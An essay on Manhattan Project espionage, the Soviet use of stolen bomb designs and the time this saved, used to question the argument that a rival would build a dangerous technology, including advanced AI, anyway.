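# Nuclear espionage and how rival weapons programs drew on the leader's own work

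## The claim that a rival will build it anyway

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. The blast was equal to about 22,000 tons of TNT, close to that of the plutonium bomb the United States had dropped on Nagasaki four years earlier. Soviet designers had copied that bomb. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) quotes a 1992 interview with the chief designer, Yulii Khariton: "Our first atomic bomb was a replica of the American." The design had reached Moscow in the second half of 1945, chiefly through Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the American bomb and spied out of communist conviction.

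A program that is behind (the follower) can draw on the work of the program that is ahead (the leader) in several ways, including nuclear espionage, the theft of secrets about nuclear weapons. Britain, China and Pakistan all drew on a leader's work, by different means. American AI companies now accuse Chinese developers of copying their models. These cases bear on the claim, often made by people defending their work on dangerous technologies, that a rival would build the same thing anyway.

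### The racing argument

That defence is part of the racing argument, the argument that one should build a dangerous technology, or build it faster, because a rival will otherwise have it first. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, gave a short version in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had just called for pacing, which means deliberately developing the most capable AI more slowly than possible. Johnson answered that companies could slow down if they liked but there could be no moratorium, because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

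Johnson left most of the reasoning unspoken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, spell it out in order to attack it. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work, but the same steps fit a bomb:

1. The technology can be built, and soon.
2. Whoever controls it while others do not will gain a decisive advantage over them.
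3. A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing to build the technology, or probably will.

Therefore the country should build it first.

The fourth premise doesn't include a date for the rival's success, but the conclusion depends on one. If the rival will succeed in 1949 whatever anyone else does, a country that holds back gains no time and faces an armed rival that year without a bomb of its own. But suppose the rival will succeed in 1949 only if somebody else builds the bomb first and lets the design leak, and would otherwise need until the mid-1950s. Holding back would then give several years in which nobody has the weapon. People who make the racing argument usually assume, without saying so, that the rival's date does not depend on what the leader does.

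Some who argue that a rival will build it anyway partly concede that the leader's work speeds the rival up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but also grants, in a passage about competition between companies, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a policy paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, Anthropic says the American task is largely to decide not to make it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up. That makes sense only if American choices can affect when China gets there. Anthropic's remedy, though, is to guard the lead better, not to stop building.

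A second version of the argument is common among developers who worry about safety. They want careful companies to reach powerful AI first and use their lead over careless ones to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin criticizes this plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks it amounts to much the same thing as open national rivalry, because its supporters also reason that they are the good side and should therefore accelerate. Copying would hurt this version of the argument most, since the plan's whole benefit depends on that lead.

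A leader can speed up a rival's program by giving the rival a reason to start, even if no documents are stolen. One of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main objections is that whether an opponent races depends partly on what the leader does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they fear that American haste could change that. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if AI really promised a decisive military advantage, the leader's rivals would have every reason to steal it. The belief that justifies the race therefore also makes the leader's work harder to protect.

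### Three situations that people run together

The independent date is when the follower would have succeeded if the leader had never built the weapon. The follower's actual date may be earlier. The lead is the time between the leader's success and the follower's. Leakage is any route by which the leader's work helps the follower, from stolen blueprints to the mere news that the weapon works.

Take an invented case in which the leader can succeed in year 0 and the follower's independent date is year 10.

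| Situation | Leader succeeds | Follower succeeds | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader builds and nothing leaks | year 0 | year 10 | 10 years |
| The leader builds and its work leaks | year 0 | year 4 | 4 years |
| The leader does not build | never | year 10 | none |

The racing argument is strongest if the leader can build in perfect secrecy. The follower then succeeds in year 10 whether or not the leader builds, so the leader gains a ten-year advantage without speeding up its rival. With leakage, the follower succeeds in year 4, and the leader's advantage lasts only four years. Someone who says at that point that the follower would have built the weapon anyway is right, but it would have taken six more years without the leaked work.

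This does not refute the racing argument. Someone who firmly believes the second premise, that the first to succeed gains a decisive advantage, can reply that a four-year lead is still far better than a rival becoming the only armed power in year 10. That may be true, but the case for racing now depends on how long the lead will last, what the leader can do with it, and what six extra years without a rival's weapon would have been worth. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage could make any advantage in AI short-lived. If they are right, the four years in the table might shrink to months.

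The American lead over the Soviet Union lasted four years and about six weeks from the first American test on 16 July 1945. We can't observe the independent date, when the Soviet Union would have had a bomb if there had been no American program. Estimates of the time saved by the stolen design don't supply that date either, although people often use them as if they did. Shamberg reports a figure of one year from several Russian publications, but it compares the real Soviet program with one that lacked the American design in a world where American bombs had still destroyed two cities. Removing the American program altogether would also remove two reasons for the Soviet effort. The physicist Georgy Flyorov urged Stalin to start research in 1942 because he suspected that the Western Allies were already at work, and the project became Stalin's first priority only after the American bombs had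 gone off. Without any of that, the Soviet bomb would probably have come more than a year later than it did, though we can only guess how much more.

Leaked work can also help a program other than the one the leader set out to beat. The United States built its bomb because it feared a German one. Germany never came close, but the American work leaked to the Soviet Union, then an ally.

### How a leader's work reaches a follower

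The routes differ a good deal in what they carry and in how far a leader can close them.

- Theft. Fuchs gave Soviet agents the design of the American plutonium bomb and the results of its first test.
- Publication. In 1935 Igor Kurchatov, later the scientific head of the Soviet project, published a book on splitting the atomic nucleus, in which he analysed experiments that physicists had carried out mostly abroad.
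- Trained people. Khariton studied at Cambridge under Ernest Rutherford, the founder of nuclear physics, and took his doctorate there in 1928, according to the Nuclear Museum, an American museum of atomic history.
- Aid. In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China to set up its nuclear program, then withdrew.
- Test traces. A nuclear explosion in the open throws radioactive dust into the air, and anyone downwind can collect it. American aircraft fitted with filters picked up dust from the Soviet test within days. Here the leader was studying the follower, but the method works in both directions.
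- Bare news. Before July 1945 no one could be sure that an atomic bomb would work. After Hiroshima every government knew.

AI has added a route of its own, distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another.

Secrecy can limit theft and publication, but it can do very little to hide the existence of a weapon that its owner means to use or to threaten with. In practice, the best that a leader who builds a bomb can hope for is that only the news of it gets out.

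Trained people are a special case because they carry tacit knowledge, skill learned by practice that documents do not fully convey. Khariton studied in Cambridge long before anyone was trying to build a bomb, so the British physicists who taught him had no secret to protect. Anyone counting what the Soviet Union owed to others has to decide whether to include such training, because if it is included, hardly any program in modern science is independent.

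### What a first bomb requires

How much work leaked information can save a rival depends on which parts of a bomb program it covers. A first program needs fissile material, a design, a large industry and people who understand the physics.

The explosion comes from a chain reaction. A neutron strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom, and the nucleus splits, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons that can split more nuclei. In a small lump of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies away. In a large or dense enough lump, the reaction grows extremely fast. Only a few materials, called fissile materials, can sustain such a reaction in a bomb. The early programs used two: uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, and plutonium-239, which people have to make. The designer has to keep the material in a state where the reaction cannot grow, and then change that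 state very quickly.

There are two basic ways to set off a fission bomb. In a gun-type bomb, such as the one dropped on Hiroshima, a charge drives one piece of uranium into another, so that together they are large enough to sustain a chain reaction. This method does not suit reactor-made plutonium, which gives off so many stray neutrons that the reaction starts early and blows the material apart before much of it has split. The Americans used implosion for plutonium instead, with explosives placed around the fissile material to squeeze it until it is dense enough to sustain the reaction. Implosion, the design that Fuchs gave away, was much harder to work out because the squeeze has to be very even.

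According to Shamberg's summary, a Soviet decree of June 1946 ordered both a plutonium bomb and a uranium bomb, under the code name "rocket engine". The new design bureau at Sarov was to have experimental models of both ready by 1 September 1947. The plutonium bomb came two years after that date, and the uranium bomb came four years after it.

Making fissile material took most of the effort, for physical reasons. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two. A plant has to exploit the slight difference in their weight, and each stage achieves so little separation that the uranium gas must pass through thousands of them. Plutonium avoids this problem, but a country must first build reactors, which turn some of their uranium-238 into plutonium, and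 then a chemical plant to extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel.

Shamberg's account of the first Soviet plant for separating uranium shows how much work was involved. Construction began in the Urals in December 1945. The workers, who included 7,000 prisoners, did almost everything by hand because most of the building machinery did not arrive until 1948 and 1949. When the first stages started up in 1948, machines broke down and almost no enriched gas reached the far end. The managers called in German specialists, who looked round for two days, said they could only have dreamed of such a plant in Germany, and could not help. Lavrentii Beria, the security chief who ran the project for Stalin, gave the managers three months to fix the plant and told them to prepare for prison if they failed. Even after repairs, the uranium was not enriched enough for a bomb. A second plant, built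 around a 6,000-ton electromagnet, had to finish the enrichment, and the uranium bomb was not ready until 1951.

The plutonium route was quicker, but it shows the same thing. Soviet scientists had the American design by the end of 1945. They had weapon-grade plutonium in April 1949 and tested the bomb that August. They spent part of the interval on the many experiments and calculations needed to check that the stolen description was genuine, but even with a perfect blueprint they could not have built the bomb until they had the plutonium.

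Checking the stolen material required first-rate physicists. Kurchatov, who received all of it, feared at first that it might be a fabrication meant to mislead Soviet science, and a country without its own physicists would have had no way to find out. The Soviet Union had the physicists it needed. It had built Europe's first cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and from 1933 it held regular conferences on nuclear physics that drew prominent foreign scientists. Some former Soviet intelligence officers later claimed that they, not the physicists, were the true fathers of the bomb, but Khariton and Smirnov reject that claim in *The Khariton version*.

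## What spies in the Manhattan Project gave Moscow

The bomb design that Fuchs supplied was one of many secrets that Soviet intelligence obtained. It had a source close to the British atomic program by the autumn of 1941, and from 1944 it had several in the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program. These sources reported to two rival Soviet services, the GRU (military intelligence) and the civilian service later known as the KGB.

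We know far more about the KGB's spies than about the GRU's. Some of the KGB's spies confessed, American codebreakers read some of its wartime cables, and in the 1990s Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer turned journalist, spent two years copying from its files by hand. According to the Wilson Center's *CWIHP Publishes The Vassiliev Notebooks Online*, his notes run to 1,115 pages, but he did not have unrestricted access to the archive, which remains closed. Historians therefore can't check most of the notes against the originals, but some closely match cables that the Americans deciphered independently. For example, both versions of a November 1944 message from the New York station describe a new source as 19 years old and the son of a furrier. Nothing comparable has come out of the GRU, so its spies may look less important than they were.

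### The first leaks were in Britain

John Cairncross, a secret communist, was private secretary to Lord Hankey, the minister whose committee supervised British atomic research. Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* reports that in the autumn of 1941 he saw a high-level report confirming that a uranium bomb was feasible and promptly leaked it to Moscow. The leak was valuable because it came so early, almost four years before Hiroshima. Cairncross insisted until his death in 1995 that he had given away nothing important, but KGB files that Russia opened in the late 1990s identify him as the source of secret papers on the British plans.

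Cairncross saw papers but could not always answer Moscow's questions. In November 1941 the KGB's New York station heard, through a doctor's gossip, that the American chemist Harold Urey was in London to work on an enormously powerful explosive. According to Vassiliev's *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated*, Moscow guessed that this meant uranium-235 and asked London to check with Cairncross, who could not discover the purpose of the visit.

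By April 1942 Moscow was sending New York questions about how the Americans separated uranium-235 in the laboratory and in the factory, how far they had got with a bomb, and how they meant to detonate it. The KGB had little use for anyone who could not help with these practical questions. In the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, the historian of Soviet espionage says that Boris Podolsky, a theorist who had published with Einstein, offered his services in 1943 and handed over a memorandum on separating uranium. But Podolsky wanted a scientific post in the Soviet Union and would not join the Manhattan Project. Haynes explains that the KGB dropped him because it had plenty of good theoretical physicists at home.

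The KGB's main source at that time was Engelbert ("Bertel") Broda, a communist scientist at a government laboratory in Cambridge. The laboratory received reports from the United States under an exchange agreement, and Broda passed them on. In March 1944 he supplied an American design for an experimental reactor, which he thought contained everything needed to build one. That summer a colleague who was leaving for Canada lent him the key to the library that held the atomic reports. The KGB copied the key, and Broda took out every American report he could get from the latest batch.

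In a November 1944 plan of action, the KGB conceded that most of Moscow's information about the American project still came from London. Roosevelt and Churchill had partly merged their programs, so the Americans could no longer protect their secrets by guarding only their own laboratories.

### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs reached the United States through the same partnership. He had fled from Germany to Britain in 1933, and the British cleared him for atomic work in 1941. According to a KGB message of January 1944, the GRU recruited him in August 1941 on the recommendation of a senior German communist. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* dates his offer to spy to 1942, but the earlier date seems better founded because the KGB wrote its message while it was taking him over from the GRU.

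Fuchs arrived in New York late in 1943 and worked on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium. On 25 February 1944 the KGB station reported that it had his first papers, and at the next meeting he brought 50 pages. Carr (2020) notes in *Oscar Seborer*, a study for Los Alamos National Laboratory, that Fuchs worked out the theory of the control system for the American diffusion plant while advising Kellex, the company that designed it. He soon became one of the very few senior scientists who knew both how to produce fissile material and how to design the weapon.

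In the summer of 1944 Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, and the KGB lost track of him. That November his courier, a Philadelphia chemist named Harry Gold, learned where he was by visiting Fuchs's sister. Fuchs met Gold at her home in February 1945, handed over his working notes and turned down 1,000 dollars. On 10 April Moscow told New York that Fuchs's information on the bomb was "of great value" and mentioned in particular the explosive method of setting it off. Fuchs had arranged to meet Gold again in New Mexico in June, when he expected to have results from the preparations for the first test.

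Klaus Fuchs worked on implosion at Los Alamos, alongside the theorists Hans Bethe and John von Neumann. As a member of the scientific staff, he could attend technical meetings across the laboratory's divisions. In the confession he dictated in January 1950, part of which appears in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said the worst thing he had done was "to give information about the principle of the design of the plutonium bomb".

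After the war Fuchs went on spying from Harwell, the British atomic research centre, and passed on early work on a hydrogen bomb. He told his interrogator that he had begun to hold some things back there and had last handed anything over in February or March 1949. Haynes thinks Fuchs played down what he did in these years, which would make the confession a minimum account of his spying.

### Theodore Hall

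Theodore Hall, a junior physicist at Los Alamos who had graduated from Harvard at 18, approached the Soviets on his own initiative. In October 1944, while on leave in New York, he went looking for a Soviet official to talk to. The director of a Soviet film company sent him to a journalist on a Russian-language newspaper, who invited him home. After nearly an hour of general conversation, Hall told the journalist about the atomic bomb and gave him a neatly written report.

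Smithsonian magazine dates Hall's first delivery to December 1944 and describes it as an update on the plutonium bomb. The KGB account that Vassiliev copied dates it to October. In that account, Hall compares the bomb to a kind of cannon, which sounds like the gun-type design. He told the journalist that his division did not work on the bomb's structure but that he could find out more.

Hall's information on implosion came later. In the spring of 1945 his college friend Saville Sax took a bus to New Mexico, pretending to be interested in the university there. Sax copied Hall's notes onto a newspaper in milk, which served as invisible ink, and burned the originals. That August Lona Cohen, an American communist, collected a sketch and documents from Hall in Albuquerque. Police were searching train passengers, so she hid the papers in a box of tissues and let a policeman hold the box while she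 looked for her ticket.

Hall worked on experiments for the plutonium bomb and Fuchs on its theory, and neither knew that the other was spying. If one of them had made a mistake, or if American counterintelligence had planted false documents on him, his account would probably have contradicted the other's. This independent check mattered greatly to Kurchatov, who feared that the intelligence might be fabricated.

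### David Greenglass and Julius Rosenberg's network

David Greenglass also reported on implosion, but he understood much less of it. He had dropped out of engineering school, and the Army happened to post him to Los Alamos as a machinist, where he worked on models of the bomb's explosive charges. He could sketch their shapes but could not explain the physics. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) records that he gave the Soviets notes, drawings and a sample of part of the triggering mechanism. Moscow does not seem to have expected physics from him. In December 1944 it wanted him to describe the laboratory's workshops, power supply and internal rules, and to say which of his colleagues were sympathetic to the Soviet Union.

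Greenglass came to the KGB through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, a New York electrical engineer who ran a large industrial and scientific spy ring. The bomb was only one of its targets. In March 1945 the KGB's New York station complained that its atomic sources were not yet providing material as good as what it had on aviation and radar.

Rosenberg never worked on the bomb himself; his part in atomic espionage was to find people who did. Before Greenglass, he found Russell McNutt, a civil engineer at Kellex, who in February 1944 provided a plan of one section of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The KGB urged McNutt to take a job at the site and offered to supplement his pay. He refused because he had a family, a comfortable apartment in New York and 20,000 dollars invested in a summer hotel. Haynes, in his Nuclear Museum interview, calls McNutt the KGB's first really active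 American source in the project. The KGB's files from 1944, though, describe him as someone who did not know Rosenberg was using him.

### Alan Nunn May, George Koval and Oscar Seborer

Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, worked on the project's reactor at Chalk River in Canada. He offered to help the Soviets early in 1945 and gave his contact about a milligram of slightly enriched uranium oxide and a tenth of a milligram of uranium-233, another fissile material. The official history of the British program, by Margaret Gowing and Lorna Arnold, records that May had no contact with weapon information.

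Alan Nunn May's exposure mattered more than the material he gave Moscow. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a GRU cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected after Moscow recalled him, and one of the documents he took with him identified May. British police arrested May in 1946, and a court sentenced him to ten years. The public thus learned, four years before it heard of Fuchs, that Soviet intelligence had penetrated the atomic project.

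George Koval's contribution is harder to judge. He was an American whose communist parents took the family to the Soviet Union in the early 1930s. After he earned an engineering degree in Moscow, the GRU sent him back to the United States as a spy. The US Army drafted him, gave him further training because of his high scores on technical tests and, by chance, assigned him to the Manhattan Project. He worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and then in Ohio until his discharge in 1946. Haynes calls him an active source throughout, but nobody outside the GRU knows what he passed, and Haynes is not sure how much of the published story is reliable.

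Historians learned of Oscar Seborer only in 2019, when Klehr and Haynes found him in FBI files. In 1955 Isidore Needleman, a New York lawyer who had worked for the Soviet trading company Amtorg, told his friend Jack Childs, an FBI informant, that Seborer "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb". The details fit a Los Alamos source in Vassiliev's notes with the cover name Godsend. Godsend was one of three brothers whom an Amtorg employee had organised. By then Seborer was out of reach, having sailed for Europe in 1951 and crossed to the Soviet bloc the next year. The FBI kept its inquiries quiet to protect Childs.

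In January 2020 the *New York Times* alleged that Seborer had probably known more than the other three Los Alamos spies and had played a crucial part in helping the Soviets copy the bomb. Carr, who went through the laboratory's records, disagrees. Seborer was an Army technician in a group that developed the electrical circuit for firing the explosives, and the laboratory lent him to a team that measured the first test. Carr doubts that Seborer knew much about the explosives themselves or the physics of the weapon, and says he would have known nothing about making uranium or plutonium for it. He thinks Seborer had access to information roughly comparable to Greenglass's.

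No known document shows what Seborer handed over, so Carr has to infer it from what he had access to. Nothing is known about Seborer's earlier work at Oak Ridge. Needleman's boast about the formula is also hard to reconcile with a 1947 KGB message, according to which Godsend's group "had hardly been used for work". Klehr and Haynes suggest that Seborer may already have spied for the GRU before the KGB took over the group in 1945. In 1944 the FBI secretly searched a GRU officer's New York apartment and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge, though these could equally have come from Koval. The Soviet Union gave Seborer the Order of the Red Star in 1964, which Klehr and Haynes take as a sign that his help was of some importance, but Carr calls the medal fairly common.

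On this evidence, Fuchs ranks first by a wide margin because he understood both the weapon and uranium separation and kept delivering for more than seven years. Hall ranks second, since his reports on implosion were independent of Fuchs's. Broda probably comes next for the reactor papers, which bore on plutonium production, followed by Cairncross for his early warning. Greenglass, McNutt and May each gave the Soviets something real but narrow. Seborer's access would put him near Greenglass, and Koval can't be ranked at all. If Russia ever opens the GRU's files, the assessment of Seborer or Koval could change greatly.

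### Why wartime security failed

Security officers under General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, read mail and listened to telephone calls, but they did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos (Wellerstein 2015, *Why spy?*).

Counterintelligence did better outside Los Alamos. In Chicago, the FBI saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, meeting a GRU officer. The Army called Hiskey up from the reserves and posted him to rural Canada for the rest of the war. In California, an FBI microphone in a Communist organiser's house picked up Joseph Weinberg, a student of the Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, offering to help the Soviet Union, and Weinberg lost his place on the project. Both men were caught because they dealt directly with people the FBI was already watching. Fuchs used Gold as his courier and Hall used a college friend, and nobody was watching either courier.

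The project also could not be selective about whom it recruited, because it needed almost every good nuclear physicist it could find. Many scientists of that generation had belonged to the left in the 1930s. The project was short of technicians too, and the Army sent it Greenglass, Koval and Seborer, all soldiers, for their technical skills.

Groves's main safeguard was to tell people only what they needed to know for their own jobs. This limited what a technician like Seborer could see, but Los Alamos gave its scientists, including Fuchs and Hall, much broader access, so they had more to give away.

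The Army and the FBI shared the work of catching spies but did not trust each other. The Army guarded the project without telling the FBI that it existed, and the FBI took a couple of years to find out. In 1944 both agencies were separately following Martin Kamen, a chemist at Berkeley, and their surveillance teams met in the doorway of the restaurant where he had gone to lunch with a KGB officer posing as a diplomat.

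Germany was the main security concern, according to Haynes, followed by Japan and Italy, roughly tied, and then the Soviet Union. Groves also worried that Congress might cut off the project's huge budget if it learned of it. He later told a congressional hearing that his security organisation had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions, not on finding disloyal people. It achieved much of what he wanted. Historians know of no successful German spy in the project, and the project stayed secret at home until Hiroshima.

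The Soviet services were weak opponents. Stalin's purges had left the KGB with one experienced officer in the United States by early 1941. To rebuild quickly, it turned to American communists, whom the FBI would naturally check first. The KGB and the GRU pursued the same scientists without telling each other, and Hiskey kept refusing the KGB because the GRU had already recruited him. When the GRU handed Fuchs over to the KGB, it specified that he should stand in a New York street with a book and a tennis ball, and that his contact should wear gloves and carry a third glove. The KGB thought these instructions ridiculous, but nobody noticed the meeting.

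### Venona and the trials

In 1946 American codebreakers began to read Soviet intelligence cables from the war years, in a project called Venona. The cipher would have been unbreakable if the Soviets had used each page of random numbers only once, but they had issued some pages twice. The codebreakers still recovered only parts of the traffic, and most of the spies appeared under cover names.

Investigators identified Fuchs by matching details in Soviet cables to his work and movements. A cable of June 1944 mentioned a report that New York had received from a source code-named Rest. The report was MSN-12, one of a numbered series by British scientists, and Fuchs had written it. In November the same source, now code-named Charles, was at Los Alamos and had telephoned his sister during a trip to Chicago. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, Fuchs's friend and superior, fitted much of the description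 but had stayed at Los Alamos when Fuchs went to Chicago. By September 1949, shortly after the Soviet atomic test, investigators were sure the source was Fuchs.

Investigators could not use the decrypted Soviet cables in court, partly because doing so would have revealed to Moscow what the Americans could read, so they needed a confession. William Skardon of MI5, the British security service, confronted Fuchs with details of his Soviet contacts. Fuchs first denied everything, then gave his statement on 27 January 1950 and pleaded guilty. *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history post, recounts that the court sentenced him to 14 years in prison on 1 March. He served nine years and then moved to East Germany.

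Fuchs didn't know his courier's real name, but his description of the man led the FBI to Gold, whom it already suspected of industrial spying. Agents found a map of Santa Fe in Gold's home, and he confessed. He also told them about a soldier he had visited in Albuquerque on one of his trips to see Fuchs. The soldier was Greenglass, who confessed and named Julius Rosenberg. The KGB had broken a basic rule by letting one courier know two sources at the same laboratory, apparently because it had nobody else to send.

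A jury convicted Julius and his wife Ethel of conspiracy to commit espionage in 1951, and the United States executed both on 19 June 1953. Historians have long accepted that Julius was a spy, but the evidence against Ethel is much weaker. Her brother, Greenglass, testified at the trial that he had seen her typing notes for the Soviets. He had earlier told the grand jury that he "never spoke to my sister about this at all", and in 2001 he admitted that he had lied about her on the stand to get leniency for himself and keep his wife out of prison.

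In 2024 the Rosenbergs' sons released a memo that Meredith Gardner, a leading Venona codebreaker, wrote on 22 August 1950, months before the trial. The Rosenberg Fund for Children's *Recently Released Documents* quotes Gardner's conclusion, drawn from a deciphered message, that Ethel knew about her husband's work but "due to ill health she did not engage in the work herself". Two years earlier Gardner had been unsure whether the Soviet phrase "did not work" meant spying or an ordinary job. The sons argue in Just Security that the later memo settles the question and shows that their mother was not a spy.

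In ABC News' *Declassified memo from US codebreaker sheds light on Ethel Rosenberg's Cold War spy case*, the historian Mark Kramer called the reading of the Russian debatable and said that other documents show Ethel taking part. Harvey Klehr, also a historian, maintained that she conspired with her husband even if she never passed on a secret. The memo does not rule that out, since a person can help a spy ring without handling its documents, and Haynes says that she and Julius together recruited Greenglass's wife as a go-between. But the memo is hard to reconcile with the typing story that the jury heard, and nobody in this dispute claims that Ethel had any atomic secrets of her own.

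Hall was never charged, although a cable had identified him by name. The New York station had not yet given him a cover name when it reported his first visit in November 1944. But the government would not reveal Venona in court, Gold had never met Hall, and Hall admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him. Officials were still writing about him in September 1954, the date of a memo titled "Second Fuchs" in Restricted Data's *Document list*. In the early 1990s, former KGB officers published memoirs about a Los Alamos spy called Perseus, whom Klehr and Haynes consider an invention meant to draw attention away from Hall. The United States published the Venona cables in 1995. Hall, by then a retired biophysicist in England, all but admitted what he had done. He died in 1999.

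## How Soviet scientists used the material and how much time it saved

By early 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov had noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates the disappearance of such papers to the end of 1940. Censorship kept new results out of the journals, but Flyorov inferred from their absence that Western governments had made the subject secret because they hoped to build a bomb.

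Soviet intelligence officers already knew much more than Flyorov did, but they didn't tell the physicists. Zhang (2023), in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*, says that both Soviet services reported between July and early October 1941 on British plans for a uranium bomb, including estimates of its power and the uranium it would need. One official proposed a commission of leading physicists to study the matter, but Beria let the proposal drop. Zhang thinks Beria feared a quarrel with Britain. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, gives two other reasons: the German army was driving towards Moscow, and Beria suspected that the information was a trap.

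The Soviet Union lost time by keeping the reports inside its intelligence services. From May 1942 the GRU wrote to the Academy of Sciences asking whether nuclear energy had a realistic military use. The Academy replied that it had no information about foreign research and thought a weapon unlikely during the war. Stalin did not order scientists to resume uranium research until 28 September 1942, about a year after the first detailed reports from London. Zhang gives much of the credit to two officials who knew something of the foreign work, Sergei Kaftanov and Vyacheslav Molotov. Kaftanov had obtained a captured German general's notebook with calculations for an atomic bomb.

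### Kurchatov's memoranda

On 27 November 1942 Kurchatov became the first nuclear physicist to write an assessment of the intelligence. He found that the Soviet Union had fallen behind Britain and the United States in every branch of uranium research, and he urged the government to expand the work. He had read, among other papers, the British MAUD report of July 1941, which concluded that 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb.

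Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich had reached almost the same figure, 10 kilograms, in 1941, but the German invasion stopped their work before they could publish. Holloway points out that the Soviet and British calculations both built on a 1940 paper by Rudolf Peierls. Peierls later recalled wondering whether he should publish it. Soviet physicists had already learned most of what the spies later supplied about this calculation from an open journal.

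The intelligence about plutonium was new to Soviet physicists, who had thought that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, was useless for a bomb. In March 1943 Kurchatov explained to Mikhail Pervukhin, one of the officials supervising the project, how uranium-238 turns into plutonium-239 after it absorbs neutrons. American research indicated that plutonium-239 splits much as uranium-235 does, so a country could make a bomb without separating uranium isotopes. By July, after more reports and his own calculations, Kurchatov had made plutonium a priority alongside uranium-235.

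Kurchatov told Pervukhin that the intelligence allowed Soviet scientists "to bypass" many "very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem", according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article on Holloway's book. He also used it to decide what to ask the spies next. In April 1943 Soviet intelligence collected more details about plutonium at his request. Later he asked how far the Americans had got with uranium oxides, uranium hexafluoride (the gas used in separation plants) and other volatile uranium compounds.

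Kurchatov knew a great deal about how others were making a bomb but had very little to make one from. Kovalchuk and colleagues report that his new Moscow laboratory started in 1943 with 20 kilograms of uranium, one gram of radium, two lathes and some metal. A year later it still had only about 100 staff. In September 1944 Kurchatov spent a month studying 3,000 new pages of intelligence. On 29 September he wrote to Beria that the Soviet effort remained completely unsatisfactory, above all in raw materials and uranium separation.

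Reports that arrived from Los Alamos around the end of 1944 described how some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, producing stray neutrons that rule out a gun-type plutonium bomb. Holloway says the problem was totally new to the Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to study. Their cyclotron had started up only that September and could make no more than traces. The warning was probably one of the most valuable things the spies supplied, because without it the physicists might have planned a plutonium gun and discovered the fault only after a reactor had made enough plutonium to measure.

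### Checking the material and copying the bomb

Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from. He suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and the physicists then worked out the results for themselves. Many believed that another Soviet group had been working on the same problem. Kurchatov gained a reputation for extraordinary intuition, but according to Holloway, his ideas often came from stolen documents.

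This secrecy meant that Soviet scientists had to redo much of the American work. They also redid it because the documents might be false. According to Zhang, their own calculations showed by early 1944 that a bomb would probably need only a few kilograms of fissile material, which agreed with the intelligence. In *Trinity at Dubna*, Reed and Kramish report from a 1996 reunion of the Soviet project's veterans that the designers at Sarov later had to measure how fast explosives detonate, what pressures they produce and how the new metals behave under compression.

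Beria knew no physics and did not trust the scientists, so he checked them in turn. When Anatolii Aleksandrov, a senior physicist, showed him a piece of plutonium, Beria asked how he could be sure what it was. Aleksandrov told him to feel that it was warm. Beria answered that someone might have heated it, and Aleksandrov invited him to stay all night and see whether it cooled. Beria also used Soviet knowledge of American bombs to test his own people. Shortly after the explosion of August 1949, he drove over to Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had watched American tests in the Pacific in 1946, and asked whether this one had looked the same.

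The American design was appealing because it had already worked. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov decided to copy it because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. Holloway adds that the Soviet bomb was probably not an exact copy, since reproducing every detail would have cost more. Reed and Kramish report that the designers resented relying on a stolen design, but they expected to be killed if the first test failed.

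Two years after testing the copy, Soviet scientists tested a better design on 24 September 1951. It had half the diameter and two-thirds of the weight of the copy, and it gave about twice the yield with much less fissile material. The first three bombs of the copied type that the new weapons plant at Sarov finished that year were already obsolete. The copy was therefore the safe choice and not the limit of Soviet ability, though the designers of the second bomb had the experience of building the first.

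### The search for uranium

No spy could supply uranium in the quantities the project needed. The first Soviet reactor took 46 tons, and the first reactor to make plutonium for bombs took 150. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, reports that Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945. The country had not developed its few known deposits in Central Asia, and Holloway says that even in August 1945 the leaders did not know where the rest of the uranium would come from.

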